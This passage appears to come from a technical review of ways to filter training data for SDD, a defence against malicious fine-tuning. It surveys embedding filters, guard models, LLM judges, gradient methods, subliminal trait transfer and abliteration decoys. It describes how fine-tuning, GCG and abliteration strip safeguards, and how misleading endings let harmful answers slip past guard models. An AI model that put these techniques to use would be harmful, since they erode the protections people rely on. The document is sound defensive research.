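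With a large pool, even a 40% rejection rate is acceptable, since it takes an average of 1.7 draws per instruction to get an accepted answer. A bigger problem is that a uniform threshold rejects long answers far more often than short ones. Adjusting the threshold to the number of segments removes most of this bias. Whole-answer scoring, by contrast, may favour long answers.

Splitting an answer into segments creates some new misses. A segment that begins "Then do the same on the other side" no longer names the subject that would have made it relevant, and help spread thinly over several segments may not push any of them above the threshold. Overlapping the segments, or repeating a title at the start of each, would reduce both problems. The whole-answer score takes only one more embedding, so a builder can use it alongside the segment scores.

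### Refusals, warnings and negated statements

Many harmless answers score high because they argue against what the instruction asks for. For example, the refusal "I can't help you get into your neighbour's house" repeats most of the request, and a leaflet on burglary prevention discusses the same doors and windows as a burglar's plan.

Frias documents how little a reversal in meaning can change the score. He audited a program that compares a rewritten instruction with the original and flags it as a change in meaning if their cosine similarity falls below 0.60. The program flagged none of the 56 rewrites that changed the meaning. One of them replaced "withhold the study drug" with "administer the study drug" and still scored 0.9608. In a leak filter, the same insensitivity leads to needless rejections of harmless answers.

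Encoders may still be able to represent negation. Negating a sentence usually changes a word or two, while restating it replaces most of the words. In Frias's naturally written examples, a reversal shared about 72% of its words with the original and a full restatement shared about 6%, so a test that compares the two mostly measures wording. When he compared reversals with paraphrases that kept as much of the original wording, the two best encoders scored the paraphrase higher in 79% to 90% of comparisons. The encoder in the audited program was near chance on these balanced pairs. Replacing it with a stronger one was not enough on its own to fix the check on separately written texts, where wording and meaning were again confounded. SDD's filter faces this harder case because the answers in its pool are also naturally written.

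Search engine researchers have studied the problem for longer. *NevIR* (2023) introduced a benchmark of document pairs that differ only in a negation, with one query for each document. A model must rank the right document first for both queries, which random guessing achieves 25% of the time. Bi-encoders, which include Sentence-BERT, did worse. They can score below chance because a model that overlooks the negation ranks the same document first for both queries, so it always gets one wrong. Cross-encoders, which process the query and document together, did slightly better than chance.

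van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducing NevIR*, repeated the tests with newer models. Some recent bi-encoders built on large language models handled negation better, and language models that reorder a whole list of documents did best, though still worse than people. Training on negation examples helped on the data set they came from, but only a cross-encoder carried the improvement over to a second one.

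#### Safe prompts close to unsafe ones

The most detailed measurements for safety-related text date from 2024. Kim and colleagues took 939 unsafe prompts from the Do-Not-Answer data set and had GPT-4 write five safe versions of each by changing a small part of it. They then measured the similarity between each unsafe prompt and its closest safe version. The average similarity ranged from 0.571 to 0.732 across the eleven encoders, after the rescaling described earlier, where 0 is the average for random pairs and 1 means identical.

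| Encoder | Rescaled similarity of unsafe prompts and their closest safe versions |
|---|---|
| LLM2vec-Mistral | 0.571 |
| Sentence-T5-XXL | 0.596 |
| text-embedding-3-large (OpenAI) | 0.636 |
| Unsup-SimCSE | 0.677 |
| SBERT-all | 0.682 |
| SBERT-paraphrase | 0.702 |
| Sup-SimCSE | 0.732 |

For SBERT-all, 0.682 corresponds to a raw cosine of about 0.71, far above the 0.27 that would reject 5% of random pairs. A filter set at 0.27 would reject a typical safe version along with the unsafe prompt. Larger versions of Sentence-T5 separated the two somewhat better than smaller ones. The supervised version of SimCSE, which learns from entailment and contradiction pairs like the original Sentence-BERT, separated them worse than the unsupervised version.

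These averages probably overstate the problem a little, because they use the closest of five versions. They also lack a comparison group of unsafe prompts that differ from the originals by equally small edits, so it is unclear how much of the similarity comes from shared wording and how much from the embeddings failing to reflect safety. The texts also did not include any answers.

Kim and colleagues also compared 250 matched pairs of safe and unsafe prompts in ten groups. The highest average similarity, 0.637, was for questions about history, where the safe prompt asks why something happened and the unsafe one asks why it was right. Pairs that differ in context, such as stealing a car in a video game and stealing one on the street, came next at 0.592. The encoders separated safe from unsafe prompts better when the pairs involved figurative language (0.359) or words with two meanings (0.419).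 A filter is therefore likely to reject harmless answers about history, fiction and games, as well as refusals and warnings.

#### Whether a better encoder would help

One remedy is to train the encoder on negation, as *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) does with examples distilled from a large language model, in which negated and hedged statements count as different from plain ones. This might reduce a leak filter's redraws, but it could also make the filter miss more leaks. "Never leave a spare key under the doormat, because burglars look there first" is a negated warning, but a burglar can still learn from it where to look. A builder who can accept the extra redraws may be better off with an encoder that places warnings close to the request.

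### Training that needs relevant answers

Chen and colleagues want irrelevant answers, but other safety training depends on the harmless, relevant answers that the filter rejects. In *Align in Depth*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) train models to respond to harmful requests with harmless answers on the same subject. They argue that a model trained only to refuse comes to rely on a single "refusal" direction in its hidden states, the vectors it computes while processing text. An attacker who removes that direction removes the safeguard. Training on varied, relevant answers should keep the model from depending on a single direction.

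To make the data, a language model rewrites each harmful request as a harmless one, keeping as much of the sentence structure and wording as possible. For example, a request about getting into a neighbour's house might become one about getting into one's own house after losing the key. The model then answers the rewritten request, and that answer becomes the safe response to the original. Because the rewrite keeps much of the wording, the answer should also be relevant to the original request, so a filter like SDD's would tend to discard the pairs the method is meant to create.

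Reversing the filter to keep only high-scoring answers would not help, because the top row of the table at the start of this section contains both harmless advice and leaks. Separating them requires another check. Zhang and colleagues use WildGuard, a guard model (a classifier that labels prompts or answers as safe or unsafe), and drop any example in which it flags the rewritten request or its answer.

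As they describe it, however, the check applies to the rewritten request and its answer, while training pairs that answer with the original request. Advice for someone locked out of their own house would pass the check, but it is a leak when paired with the original request about the neighbour's house. Close rewriting probably produces more such leaks than random matching does. The check would need to compare the answer with the original harmful request to catch them.

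### Benign data that weakens safeguards

Some training data makes a model less safe without helping with any particular harmful request. In *What's in Your "Safe" Data?*, He, Xia and Henderson (2024) looked for ordinary examples that make a safety-trained model more willing to comply with harmful requests. They searched two public data sets, Dolly and Alpaca (which also supplies answers to SDD), after using keyword matching to remove examples with malicious prompts or explicitly harmful content.

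They ranked the remaining examples by similarity to a handful of known harmful ones and fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on the top 100. One ranking used the cosine similarity of the model's hidden states at the end of each answer. The other used gradients, the directions in which training on an example would move the model's weights. GPT-3.5 then graded the model's replies to 520 harmful instructions. The table gives the share of replies that received the worst grade, averaged over five runs.

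| Training data (100 examples unless stated) | Alpaca | Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 13.0% | 8.2% |
| Closest by hidden states | 71.0% | 31.8% |
| Closest by gradients | 66.5% | 53.3% |
| Whole data set | 34.6% | 44.8% |

The original model had a rate of 0%. Training on 100 explicitly harmful examples raised it to 65.8%, and training on the 100 Alpaca examples closest by hidden states raised it further. The selected examples were mostly lists, bullet points and mathematics. A list of holiday destinations doesn't help anyone commit a crime, so there would be no reason for SDD's filter to reject it.

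In their experiment, He and colleagues kept each benign answer with its own question, whereas SDD attaches it to a harmful instruction. Whether list-like answers weaken safeguards in that setting is untested. They might, because when a reply to a harmful request opens like a numbered set of instructions, it resembles the start of a compliant answer. He and colleagues found that the first few tokens of an answer gave the most informative gradients, and used only the first ten. But the lists also train SDD's model to give irrelevant content, which might cancel the effect.

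Their results suggest that filtering by gradients, raised earlier as an alternative to sentence embeddings, would probably require both harmful and safe reference answers. Ranking Alpaca examples only by closeness to harmful answers did not work. The closest 100 led to a rate of 46.6%, and the most distant 100 to 53.1%. The ranking became useful once it also counted distance from safe answers to the same harmful instructions. The top 100 then led to a rate of 66.5%, and the bottom 100 to 3.8%.

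### Traits passed on through unrelated text

Cloud and colleagues (2025) reported subliminal learning, in which training data passes on a trait that no reader would find in it. In the procedure described in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a "teacher" model receives a hidden instruction, such as to love cats, and continues sequences of random numbers. The researchers discard every reply that contains anything except numbers and fine-tune a "student" model on the rest. The student then often names the cat when asked for its favourite animal. In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026), a student with seven billion parameters did so in 91.1% of its answers, compared with 3.1% before training and 2.9% for a control student whose teacher had no such instruction.

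No similarity filter could catch this, because the numbers have nothing to do with cats or with a harmful instruction. The filter also examines one pair at a time, while the trait seems to be spread across thousands of examples that each look harmless.

However, the effect is strongest when teacher and student start from the same base model, and it also depends on how the student is trained. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained students on 25,800 number sequences from a cat-loving teacher. With low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small addition to the weights instead of the weights themselves, the student named the cat 87% of the time when this addition was smallest. With full fine-tuning, it did so only 3% of the time, though full fine-tuning can also pass on the trait given far more data. Nief and colleagues had reported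 that transfer is strongest when the addition is of intermediate size. Feng and colleagues dispute this, finding that transfer declines steadily as the addition gets larger once they tune the learning rate separately for each size.

The student's answers also depend on the setting. In one experiment by Nief and colleagues, the student learned under a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) that introduced it as ChatGPT. When asked for its favourite animal under the same prompt, it named the wolf, its teacher's favourite, 97.9% of the time. Without a system prompt, it named the wolf 13.0% of the time, not far above the 8.9% before training.

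A student model may also pick up a topic from its teacher without the teacher's attitude towards it. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) trained students on numbers from teachers that either loved or hated cats. When asked which animal they love, students of the cat-haters named the cat in 39% of answers and students of the cat-lovers in 42%, compared with 8% for the original model, so the students had mostly picked up the topic. But with the colour crimson, the teacher's attitude did affect the answers.

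A variant called phantom transfer uses data closer to SDD's. Feng and colleagues describe a teacher that answers ordinary Alpaca instructions instead of continuing numbers, with filters that remove every answer referring to the hidden preference. The student still acquires the preference, and this can happen even when the two models have different base models. However, follow-up studies found that the filtered answers often keep faint traces of the preference that people and language models can spot.

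For a random-matching data set, the risk depends on where the pool's answers come from. Answers written by people involve no teacher model. If the builder instead generates the pool with a model related to the one being trained, perhaps one with unwanted behaviors, the conditions are much closer to those of these experiments. In that case, knowing which model wrote the answers, and under what system prompt, is more useful than any score computed from the text.

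## Other checks on training answers

A similarity score takes little computation, but it measures relevance, and finding leaks requires knowing whether an answer helps with a harmful request. Other checks use more information about the question-answer pair or the model that will train on it. The table lists each check's inputs, output and computational requirements.

| Check | Input | Output | Computation |
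|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence encoder | Instruction and answer, separately | Similarity score | One short run per text, reusable |
| Cross-encoder | Instruction and answer, together | Relevance score | One short run per pair |
| Guard model | The pair, or the answer alone | "Safe" or "unsafe", with a probability | One run of a model with a few billion parameters |
| LLM judge | The pair and a written question | A verdict, with reasons if requested | One run of a larger model, plus the text it writes |
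| Hidden states | The pair, often with reference examples | A score for how harmful the pair is as training data | One forward pass through a language model |
| Gradients | The pair and reference examples | Closeness to unsafe examples | A forward pass and at least part of a backward pass |

Nobody appears to have measured any of these checks on accidental leaks in randomly matched data. The results below come from related tasks.

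### Scoring both texts together

A cross-encoder processes the instruction and the answer as one input, so a sentence about doors can get a different vector when the instruction is about burglary. A final layer turns the result into a single score. For search engines, developers train the model to give high scores to passages that answer the query.

Cross-encoders are fast enough for SDD's 8,000 pairs, but every redraw creates a new pair that requires another run. The two texts in a pair also share one input limit, so the end of a long answer may be cut off.

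Cross-encoders have modest measured advantages over bi-encoders on unfamiliar topics and on negation. A cross-encoder trained for search still scores relevance, so it may rank advice on burglar alarms as high as a locksmith's guide. A builder with labelled leaks could instead train it to predict the label. The 406 known leaks suggested earlier for setting thresholds would make a small training set, and the builder would need more leaks to test the result.

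### Guard models

Companies use guard models to screen users' prompts and chatbots' replies. *Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning* (2025) tests how well they screen training data. The researchers ran two guard models on PureBad, a data set of only harmful examples. For each one, they discarded every example it labelled unsafe and fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on the rest. GPT-4o then judged the fine-tuned model's replies to harmful requests from AdvBench. Before fine-tuning, 90.19% of Llama's replies were safe.

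| Filter | Harmful examples missed | Safe replies after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | All kept | 3.27% |
| Llama Guard 3 (8 billion parameters) | 18% | 56.35% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 (2 billion) | 3% | 79.23% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, answers with a misleading ending | 34% | 14.81% |

The smaller guard model missed far fewer examples, which the researchers suggest may be due to differences in the safety policies behind the two models. Even the 3% that Granite Guardian missed lowered the share of safe replies by 11 percentage points.

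The last row shows a weakness of giving each example a single label. When the researchers added the same harmless-sounding ending to every harmful answer, Granite Guardian missed 34% of them. Alpaca answers aren't written to deceive a guard model, but a long, otherwise harmless guide with one passage useful for causing harm could be missed in the same way.

#### Scoring an answer as it unfolds

Their remedy is to apply the guard model to unfinished answers. They split each answer into chunks of a few words. After each chunk, the guard model processes the prompt and the answer so far and produces a raw score, or logit, for each of the labels "safe" and "unsafe". The difference between the two gives the probability of "safe" after chunk $k$:

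$$v_k = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\ell_{\text{safe}}-\ell_{\text{unsafe}})}}.$$

In one constructed example, the answer opens with a refusal, then makes a harmful suggestion and closes with another refusal. The score rises, drops sharply and rises again.

The method keeps the whole example but changes how the model learns from each part. For every token in chunk $k$, training minimises

$$v_k\,L_{\text{CE}} + (1-v_k)\,\lambda\,L_{\text{KL}}.$$

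$L_{\text{CE}}$ is the cross-entropy loss of ordinary fine-tuning. $L_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the model's predictions have moved from those of the original, safety-trained model, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. The model therefore learns to imitate the safe parts and stays close to its old behaviour on the unsafe ones.

On PureBad, this raised the share of safe replies from 79.23% with plain filtering to 89.42% on AdvBench, and from 56.36% to 72.12% on a second test, HEx-PHI. The paper's headline improvement of 20.41% is the average of the two relative gains. The new method also depended less on the choice of guard model. Switching to one that missed more examples lowered plain filtering's score by 22.88 points and the new method's by only 3.84. The advantage was smaller on a more ordinary mixture of nine parts mathematics, one part harmful examples and one part safe examples, where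 plain filtering reached 94.23% on AdvBench and the new method 97.50%.

The paper also includes a theorem that the fine-tuned model's harmfulness is at most the original model's harmfulness plus $\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$ plus the guard model's worst-case miss rate, where $\varepsilon$ is the average divergence between the original and fine-tuned models. By Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, the bound holds even without the miss rate, and for any fine-tuned model, whatever the training method. The theorem is therefore not evidence for this method in particular, and the support for it comes from the experiments.

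For SDD, the builder does not need the new loss, because another answer is always available. The builder only needs to compute $v_k$ after each chunk and draw another answer if the lowest value falls below a threshold. Scoring a 138-token answer every ten tokens takes 14 runs of the guard model, or 112,000 runs for 8,000 pairs.

The 3% miss rate probably does not apply to leaks. PureBad's answers are openly harmful, whereas a guard model that processes only the answer should label advice on a jammed lock as safe. All of SDD's instructions are harmful, so a guard model that also processes the instruction might label a pair unsafe even if the answer is a recipe for bread. The builder would need to measure how often the guard model rejects harmless random pairs before relying on it.

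### LLM judges

An LLM judge can assess directly whether an answer helps with the instruction. The builder can explain in the prompt that the text was written for another purpose and that sharing a subject with the instruction doesn't count as helping. The builder can also ask the judge to quote the passage that helps, so a person can quickly check a positive verdict.

*Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the average length of an Alpaca answer as 138 tokens. With a short instruction and about 400 tokens for the question and its explanations, each pair takes roughly 560 tokens, and 8,000 pairs take about 4.5 million. At an assumed price of one dollar per million tokens, that is $4.50, plus a little for the verdicts. LIMA's answers are generally longer than Alpaca's, so the real cost would be somewhat higher.

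The published results for judges as data filters are poor, but in each case the researchers asked a different question. Choi, Du and Li (2024), in *Safety-Aware Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, used a judge as a baseline for their own method. They asked it "Is the following data sample harmful to use for fine-tuning?" and allowed only yes or no. Llama 2 identified harmful examples less accurately than random selection. Vicuna, also from 2023, rejected most of the data set, so they did not train a model on the rest.

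In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) used a newer judge, Qwen 3 8B, to rate all 939,343 examples in Tulu 3, a public fine-tuning data set, on a detailed scale from 0 to 5. They gave the judge both the prompt and the answer. They then removed the worst-rated 20%, trained three small models on the rest and attacked them with GCG, which searches for a string of tokens that makes a model comply with a harmful request. The attack's success rate differed by at most two percentage points from its rate on models trained on all the data.

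Removing less data worked better. For Llama 3.2 1B, the success rate was 38% without filtering, 35% after removing the worst-rated 10%, and 43% after removing 40%. Reddy and colleagues conclude that beyond about 10% the judge begins to remove data that supports safety.

Neither question is good for finding leaks. Every SDD pair contains a harmful instruction, so a judge could reasonably call all of them harmful to train on. The 0-to-5 scale rates whether a text is appropriate for a general audience. It assigns one point for mild swearing and two for financial advice without a disclaimer, neither of which matters here. A builder should instead ask whether the answer helps with the specific instruction, then test the judge on known leaks and on harmless answers about the same subjects. Today's judges are much more capable than Llama 2, so the 2024 result is weak evidence of how well they would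 do.

### Signals inside the model

Three methods score an example by what happens inside a language model as it processes the example. They were built to find training data that makes a model less safe, such as the harmless lists and mathematics that He and colleagues found, rather than answers that leak harmful information. A method can be good at finding such data and still miss a leak, such as a courier's tips on telling whether anyone is at home.

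#### Hidden states

Choi and colleagues call their method SAFT. It takes a vector of hidden states $z_i$ for each training example, subtracts the average vector, and finds the direction $v_1$ along which the examples vary most. The score of an example is

$$s_i = (z_i \cdot v_1)^2.$$

Harmful examples are assumed to lie far from the centre and therefore to largely determine this direction. The threshold is chosen using 100 labelled examples.

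The SAFT experiments used sets of 3,000 BeaverTails examples, of which 10% to 30% were harmful. With 25% harmful examples, Llama 2 gave harmful replies in 39.9% of cases after ordinary fine-tuning and in 28.8% after SAFT filtered the data. When the same number of examples were removed at random instead, the rate was 37.9%.

SAFT achieved this with fairly low accuracy. In the set with 30% harmful examples, the best version had an AUROC of 0.687, which is the probability that a random harmful example scores above a random benign one. Its reported precision and recall imply that it removed 982 examples, including 530 of the 900 harmful ones. Yet training on the filtered data led to harmful replies 29.6% of the time, slightly less than the 32.0% from removing exactly the examples labelled harmful. Choi and colleagues infer that some examples labelled benign also damage safety and that SAFT removes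 them. If so, SAFT works partly by removing data that leaks no harmful information.

SAFT also needs harmful examples to be common. Eight leaks among 8,000 pairs would be too few to determine the main direction of variation, which would more likely reflect the subject or length of the texts.

Li and colleagues avoid this problem by supplying reference examples. Their method, LARF, first looks for the layer that most affects refusals. It strengthens and weakens each layer's weights by 10% or 20% and counts how many borderline but harmless requests the model refuses. In Llama 3, the 13th layer had the largest effect. LARF then averages that layer's hidden states over harmful instructions with harmful answers, and over the same instructions with refusals. An example with hidden state $r$ gets the score

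$$\cos(r, r_{\text{unsafe}}) - \cos(r, r_{\text{safe}}).$$

Like SDD's filter, the formula uses cosine similarity, but its vectors come from a layer that affects refusals, whereas SDD's are trained to represent meaning.

To test the ranking, Li and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 on the 1,000 Alpaca examples with the highest scores. The rate of harmful replies on HarmBench rose from 3.5% to 39%, compared with 18.5% after training on 1,000 random examples. Training on the 1,000 lowest-scoring examples reduced the rate to 0%. Of the highest-scoring examples, 872 were point-by-point answers, and their average length was 349 tokens.

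Removing high-scoring data had smaller effects. The LARF experiments took 10,000 examples each from data sets on programming, medicine and mathematics, and compared removing the 2,000 highest-scoring examples with removing 2,000 at random. Across three models, the rate of the most harmful replies was 0.5 to 6 percentage points lower than with random removal in eight of the nine comparisons, and the same in the ninth. LARF took half an hour to score Alpaca on one graphics processor, while the gradient method by He and colleagues took three hours on four.

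#### Gradients

Reddy and colleagues made gradient filtering cheap enough for very large data sets. A full gradient has as many numbers as the model has weights, so they compress it. In each layer they use, random projections reduce the gradient to a 32-by-32 matrix, which they approximate by the product of two vectors, $u$ and $v$, with 32 numbers each. The similarity between a training example and an unsafe reference example, marked with a prime, is then

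$$\sum_{\ell} (u_\ell \cdot u'_\ell)(v_\ell \cdot v'_\ell),$$

where the sum runs over layers. They use only the last four of the model's transformer blocks, which avoids most of the backward pass.

The references were 43,469 prompts with unsafe answers from the SafeRLHF data set. The gradients came from a model with 0.6 billion parameters, and scoring all of Tulu 3 took about an hour on eight H100 processors. Filtering removed the 20% of examples closest to the unsafe answers, nearly 188,000, and models were trained on the rest. The table gives the success rate of the GCG attack, averaged over three training runs.

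| Model | Full data | LLM judge | Two-sided gradients | *Follow the Gradient* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7% | 47.3% | 46.3% | 37.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38.0% | 39.0% | 35.3% | 30.3% |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48.3% | 46.3% | 49.0% | 41.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7% | 8.7% | 9.3% | 7.0% |

The two-sided version is their implementation of He and colleagues' ranking, which also counts distance from safe answers. The new results suggest that, with many more references and gradients from the whole answer, a gradient filter may not need safe reference answers. The models' scores on general, mathematical and programming tests stayed close to those of models trained on the full data. As with the judge, removing too much was counterproductive. With 40% removed, the rate for Llama 3.2 1B was back up to 39%.

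The removed examples again do not look like leaks. They more often contained failed attempts to run Python code, simple programming tasks or arithmetic word problems. Reddy and colleagues stress that these patterns are only suggestive. They raise the possibility that direct answers reinforce a general habit of complying.

Reference-based methods could still be somewhat useful for SDD, because a leak pairs a harmful instruction with an answer that helps with it, just as the unsafe reference examples do. However, SDD's harmless pairs also combine a harmful instruction with a fluent answer that isn't a refusal, so all the pairs may score high. A builder could test this by scoring known leaks and ordinary random matches that have the same instructions. The result may also depend on the model. In a separate experiment, gradients from a fine-tuned Mistral model separated insecure from secure code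 with an AUROC of 0.865, but those from a fine-tuned Qwen model reached only 0.604.

### Cosine similarity for choosing safety examples

Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025) compared cosine similarity directly with other ways of selecting safety data to find which safety examples best protect a model during ordinary fine-tuning. Their paper, *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, also appeared at EMNLP as *How to Fine-Tune Safely on a Budget* (2025). They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 20,000 Alpaca examples and added 50 to 1,000 examples from a pool of 2,483 safe ones.

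The cosine baseline uses a Sentence-BERT checkpoint, all-mpnet-base-v2, to embed each candidate's instruction and answer together. It averages the candidate's similarity to BeaverTails examples from each harm category, assigns the candidate to the closest category, and keeps the highest-scoring candidates in each. The paper's preferred method, SSS-B, has a language model label the categories and then draws refusals of harmful instructions evenly from all of them. The table gives the average harmfulness of the trained models' replies on a scale from 0 to 4. Without any safety examples, the average was 2.37.

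| Safety examples added | Random | Cosine similarity | SSS-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.16 | 2.04 | 2.07 |
| 100 | 1.84 | 1.91 | 1.59 |
| 150 | 1.48 | 1.29 | 1.19 |
| 250 | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| 350 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| 500 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| 1,000 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.53 |

Cosine selection did better than random selection at five of the seven sizes and better than SSS-B at four. Pham and colleagues report one result per size for cosine selection because it always picks the same examples. Training still varies from run to run, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

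The comparison supports the view that Sentence-BERT scores can sort texts by type of harm, but it does not test leak filtering, where high-scoring texts are rejected and a few rare errors matter. In one respect it counts against the filter. The reference examples could include unsafe answers, while all the candidates were safe, so the method could use unsafe texts to find safe ones on the same subject. This works only if the score depends much more on subject than on safety, whereas a leak filter has to separate safe from unsafe texts on the same subject.

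### Decoys that stay on topic

*Fool's Gold* (Russinovich, 2026) proposes a defence against abliteration, an attack that edits a model's weights to remove the direction in its hidden states that leads to refusals. The defence uses training answers that are deliberately relevant. The defended model should refuse as usual before the attack, but afterwards give fluent answers that are often wrong in one critical respect, with no sign of which answers are wrong. A harmless analogy is a bread recipe that is correct except for an oven temperature at which the loaf will never bake.

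A similarity filter would reject almost every such decoy, and a judge would find most of its content correct, so the check has to cover individual elements. Russinovich starts with hazardous requests that the original model always refuses. He removes the refusals with the attack, collects the model's answers and keeps only those that an LLM judge rates as capable. The attacked model then rewrites each answer with exactly one critical element changed, such as a quantity, a temperature, a time or the order of the steps. Topic, tone, format and length should stay the same.

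A verification loop checks whether the changed element would make the procedure fail and whether the other elements are intact. If either check fails, the model writes a new version. Further checks screen for wording that could reveal the decoy. Between 91% and 100% of the decoys passed, depending on the model.

This method takes much more work than random matching. If each answer had ten critical elements, 8,000 decoys would need 80,000 element checks, plus more for every rewrite. Errors also matter more, because every decoy begins as a real answer to a hazardous request. Suppose 10% of rewrites leave the procedure workable and the check misses 5% of those. About 44 of 8,000 accepted decoys would be usable harmful answers, compared with eight leaks from unfiltered random matching at the base rate assumed earlier. Even a successful decoy contains correct information in every element that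 wasn't changed.

Seven of the eight models tested met the preset success criteria. After the attack, 51% to 90% of their answers to new hazardous requests contained a flaw that a judge considered fatal, 27 to 84 percentage points more than for undefended models. Attackers can recover some of the correct content by sampling repeatedly. With 64 answers per request from Qwen3-14B, taking the consensus on each element produced a fully usable procedure for 8.3% of requests. The figure was 41.7% for an attacker who could also check whether a proposed value was right. Russinovich acknowledges that safe deployment would require stronger supervision of the decoys' content.

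In one of his control experiments, he trained Qwen3-14B in the ordinary way to write a harmless marker in response to certain prompts. The marker appeared in 78.31% of responses before abliteration and 0.14% afterwards. When he simulated abliteration during training, the marker appeared in 0.55% of responses before abliteration and 99.98% afterwards. SDD trains its irrelevant answers in the ordinary way, so abliteration might remove them too, although SDD is meant to resist a different attack, malicious fine-tuning.

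### Embeddings first, then a judge

A builder can use the sentence encoder, which is fast, to pick out the closest pairs of instructions and answers. A judge, which can assess whether an answer helps, then decides which of those pairs are leaks. The builder should draw the random answers first and shortlist only among the resulting pairs. Sending the judge the 20 closest answers in the whole pool for each instruction would take 160,000 judgements, but only about three of the 8,000 random draws from the pool of 50,000 would pair an instruction with one of its 20 closest answers.

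The builder draws and scores answers as before, but a score above the threshold now sends the pair to the judge, and only a positive verdict leads to a new draw. Let $t_1$ and $f_1$ be the shares of leaks and of harmless answers that reach the shortlist, and $t_2$ and $f_2$ the shares of those that the judge rejects. With a base rate of $p$, the share of draws that end in an accepted pair is

$$A = p(1-t_1t_2) + (1-p)(1-f_1f_2).$$

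The builder needs $8000/A$ draws on average. The judge assesses a share $p\,t_1+(1-p)f_1$ of them, and $8000\,p(1-t_1t_2)/A$ leaks remain.

The table uses the earlier strict setting for the shortlist, which puts 99% of leaks and 30% of harmless answers above the threshold, and a base rate of 1 leak in 1,000 answers. It assumes the judge catches 95% of the leaks it assesses and rejects 5% of the harmless answers. Each judgement takes 560 tokens. All the error rates are illustrative.

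| Design | Answers drawn | Judgements | Tokens | Expected leaks left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder alone rejects | 11,440 | 0 | 0 | 0.11 |
| Judge alone rejects | 8,430 | 8,430 | 4.7 million | 0.42 |
| Encoder shortlists, judge decides | 8,130 | 2,440 | 1.4 million | 0.48 |
| Either can reject | 12,040 | 8,420 | 4.7 million | 0.006 |

The shortlist avoids about 70% of the judgements and leaves only slightly more leaks than judging every pair. It leaves more leaks than using the strict encoder alone, because the judge accepts some that the encoder would have rejected. But it discards about 1.5% of harmless answers, compared with 30% for the encoder alone, which keeps more chemistry, law and medicine in the data. This makes the shortlist a better choice than the encoder alone if the pool is small or the mix of subjects matters.

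With a large pool, rejecting an answer if either check flags it is safer. The figure of 0.006 holds only if the two checks make independent errors, which is optimistic. An indirect leak, such as the letter to donors that would suit a charity scam, could easily get past both.

The shortlist also depends on the encoder, since leaks that score below the threshold never reach the judge. If the encoder separated leaks from harmless answers only half as well, a shortlist containing 90% of the leaks would also contain 45% of the harmless answers. The judge would then assess about 3,690 pairs, and 1.2 leaks would remain on average.

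At one dollar per million tokens, having an LLM judge assess only a shortlist from 8,000 pairs saves a little over three dollars, so a builder may as well have it assess every pair. Shortlisting is worthwhile for data sets the size of Tulu 3, where it would save nearly $400, or when people do the judging. At half a minute per pair, it reduces the reading time for 8,000 pairs from about 70 hours to 20.

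## What tests of the trained models show

Finding out whether any leaks left in the training pairs do harm requires testing a trained model. Chen and colleagues tested several models trained on SDD's filtered pairs but none trained on unfiltered ones, so their results show the effect of the whole defence rather than of filtering alone.

### SDD's own results

Chen and colleagues applied SDD to two seven-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2. Llama2-7b is only pre-trained, while Llama2-7b-chat is also trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful ones. They then fine-tuned each model on 10, 50 or 100 harmful examples and used an existing benchmark to score its answers from 1 (safest) to 5 (most harmful). The table gives the harmfulness rate, which is the share of answers that scored 5, with the average score in brackets.

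| Model | Before any attack | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7b-chat | 0.3% (1.06) | 50.0% (3.58) | 80.3% (4.52) | 80.0% (4.54) |
| Llama2-7b-chat with SDD | 0% (2.14) | 0% (2.14) | 0% (2.57) | 0% (1.57) |
| Llama2-7b | 26.7% (3.17) | 56.7% (3.97) | 46.7% (3.63) | 43.3% (3.38) |
| Llama2-7b with SDD | 15.1% (2.39) | 15.1% (2.66) | 21.2% (2.67) | 18.1% (2.97) |

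On the chat model, SDD stayed at zero throughout, while the next best method in the comparison, a preference-training algorithm called SimPO, ended at 34.2% after 100 examples.

Answers can be harmful even when the rate is 0%, as Chen and colleagues point out, because an answer that scores 4 does not count. With SDD, the chat model's average score before any attack was about twice that of the undefended model. After the attack with 50 examples, it was 2.57. With no top scores, an average that high means that more than half of the answers scored above 1. *SPARD* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a different defence, uses the same five-point scale but counts every answer that scores above 2. By that rule, at least 28% of those answers would have counted as harmful. However, the scale has no obvious place for fluent text on the wrong subject, so some of the middling scores may have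 little to do with harm.

The SDD paper does not give the number of test prompts, and its figures suggest that some tests were very small. SDD's rates on Llama2-7b match 5, 5, 7 and 6 answers out of 33, and the average scores also fit that number. A true rate between about 5% and 32% could plausibly produce 5 out of 33, so the rise from 15.1% to 21.2% may be chance. The four averages for the chat model with SDD equal 15, 15, 18 and 11 divided by seven. If the test had only seven answers, a model that gets the top score 35% of the time would still get no top scores in one test out of 20. The undefended chat model's 0.3% requires at least 250 answers. Larger tests could produce the same SDD figures by coincidence, but without the number of prompts, readers cannot tell how precise the chat model's 0% with SDD is.

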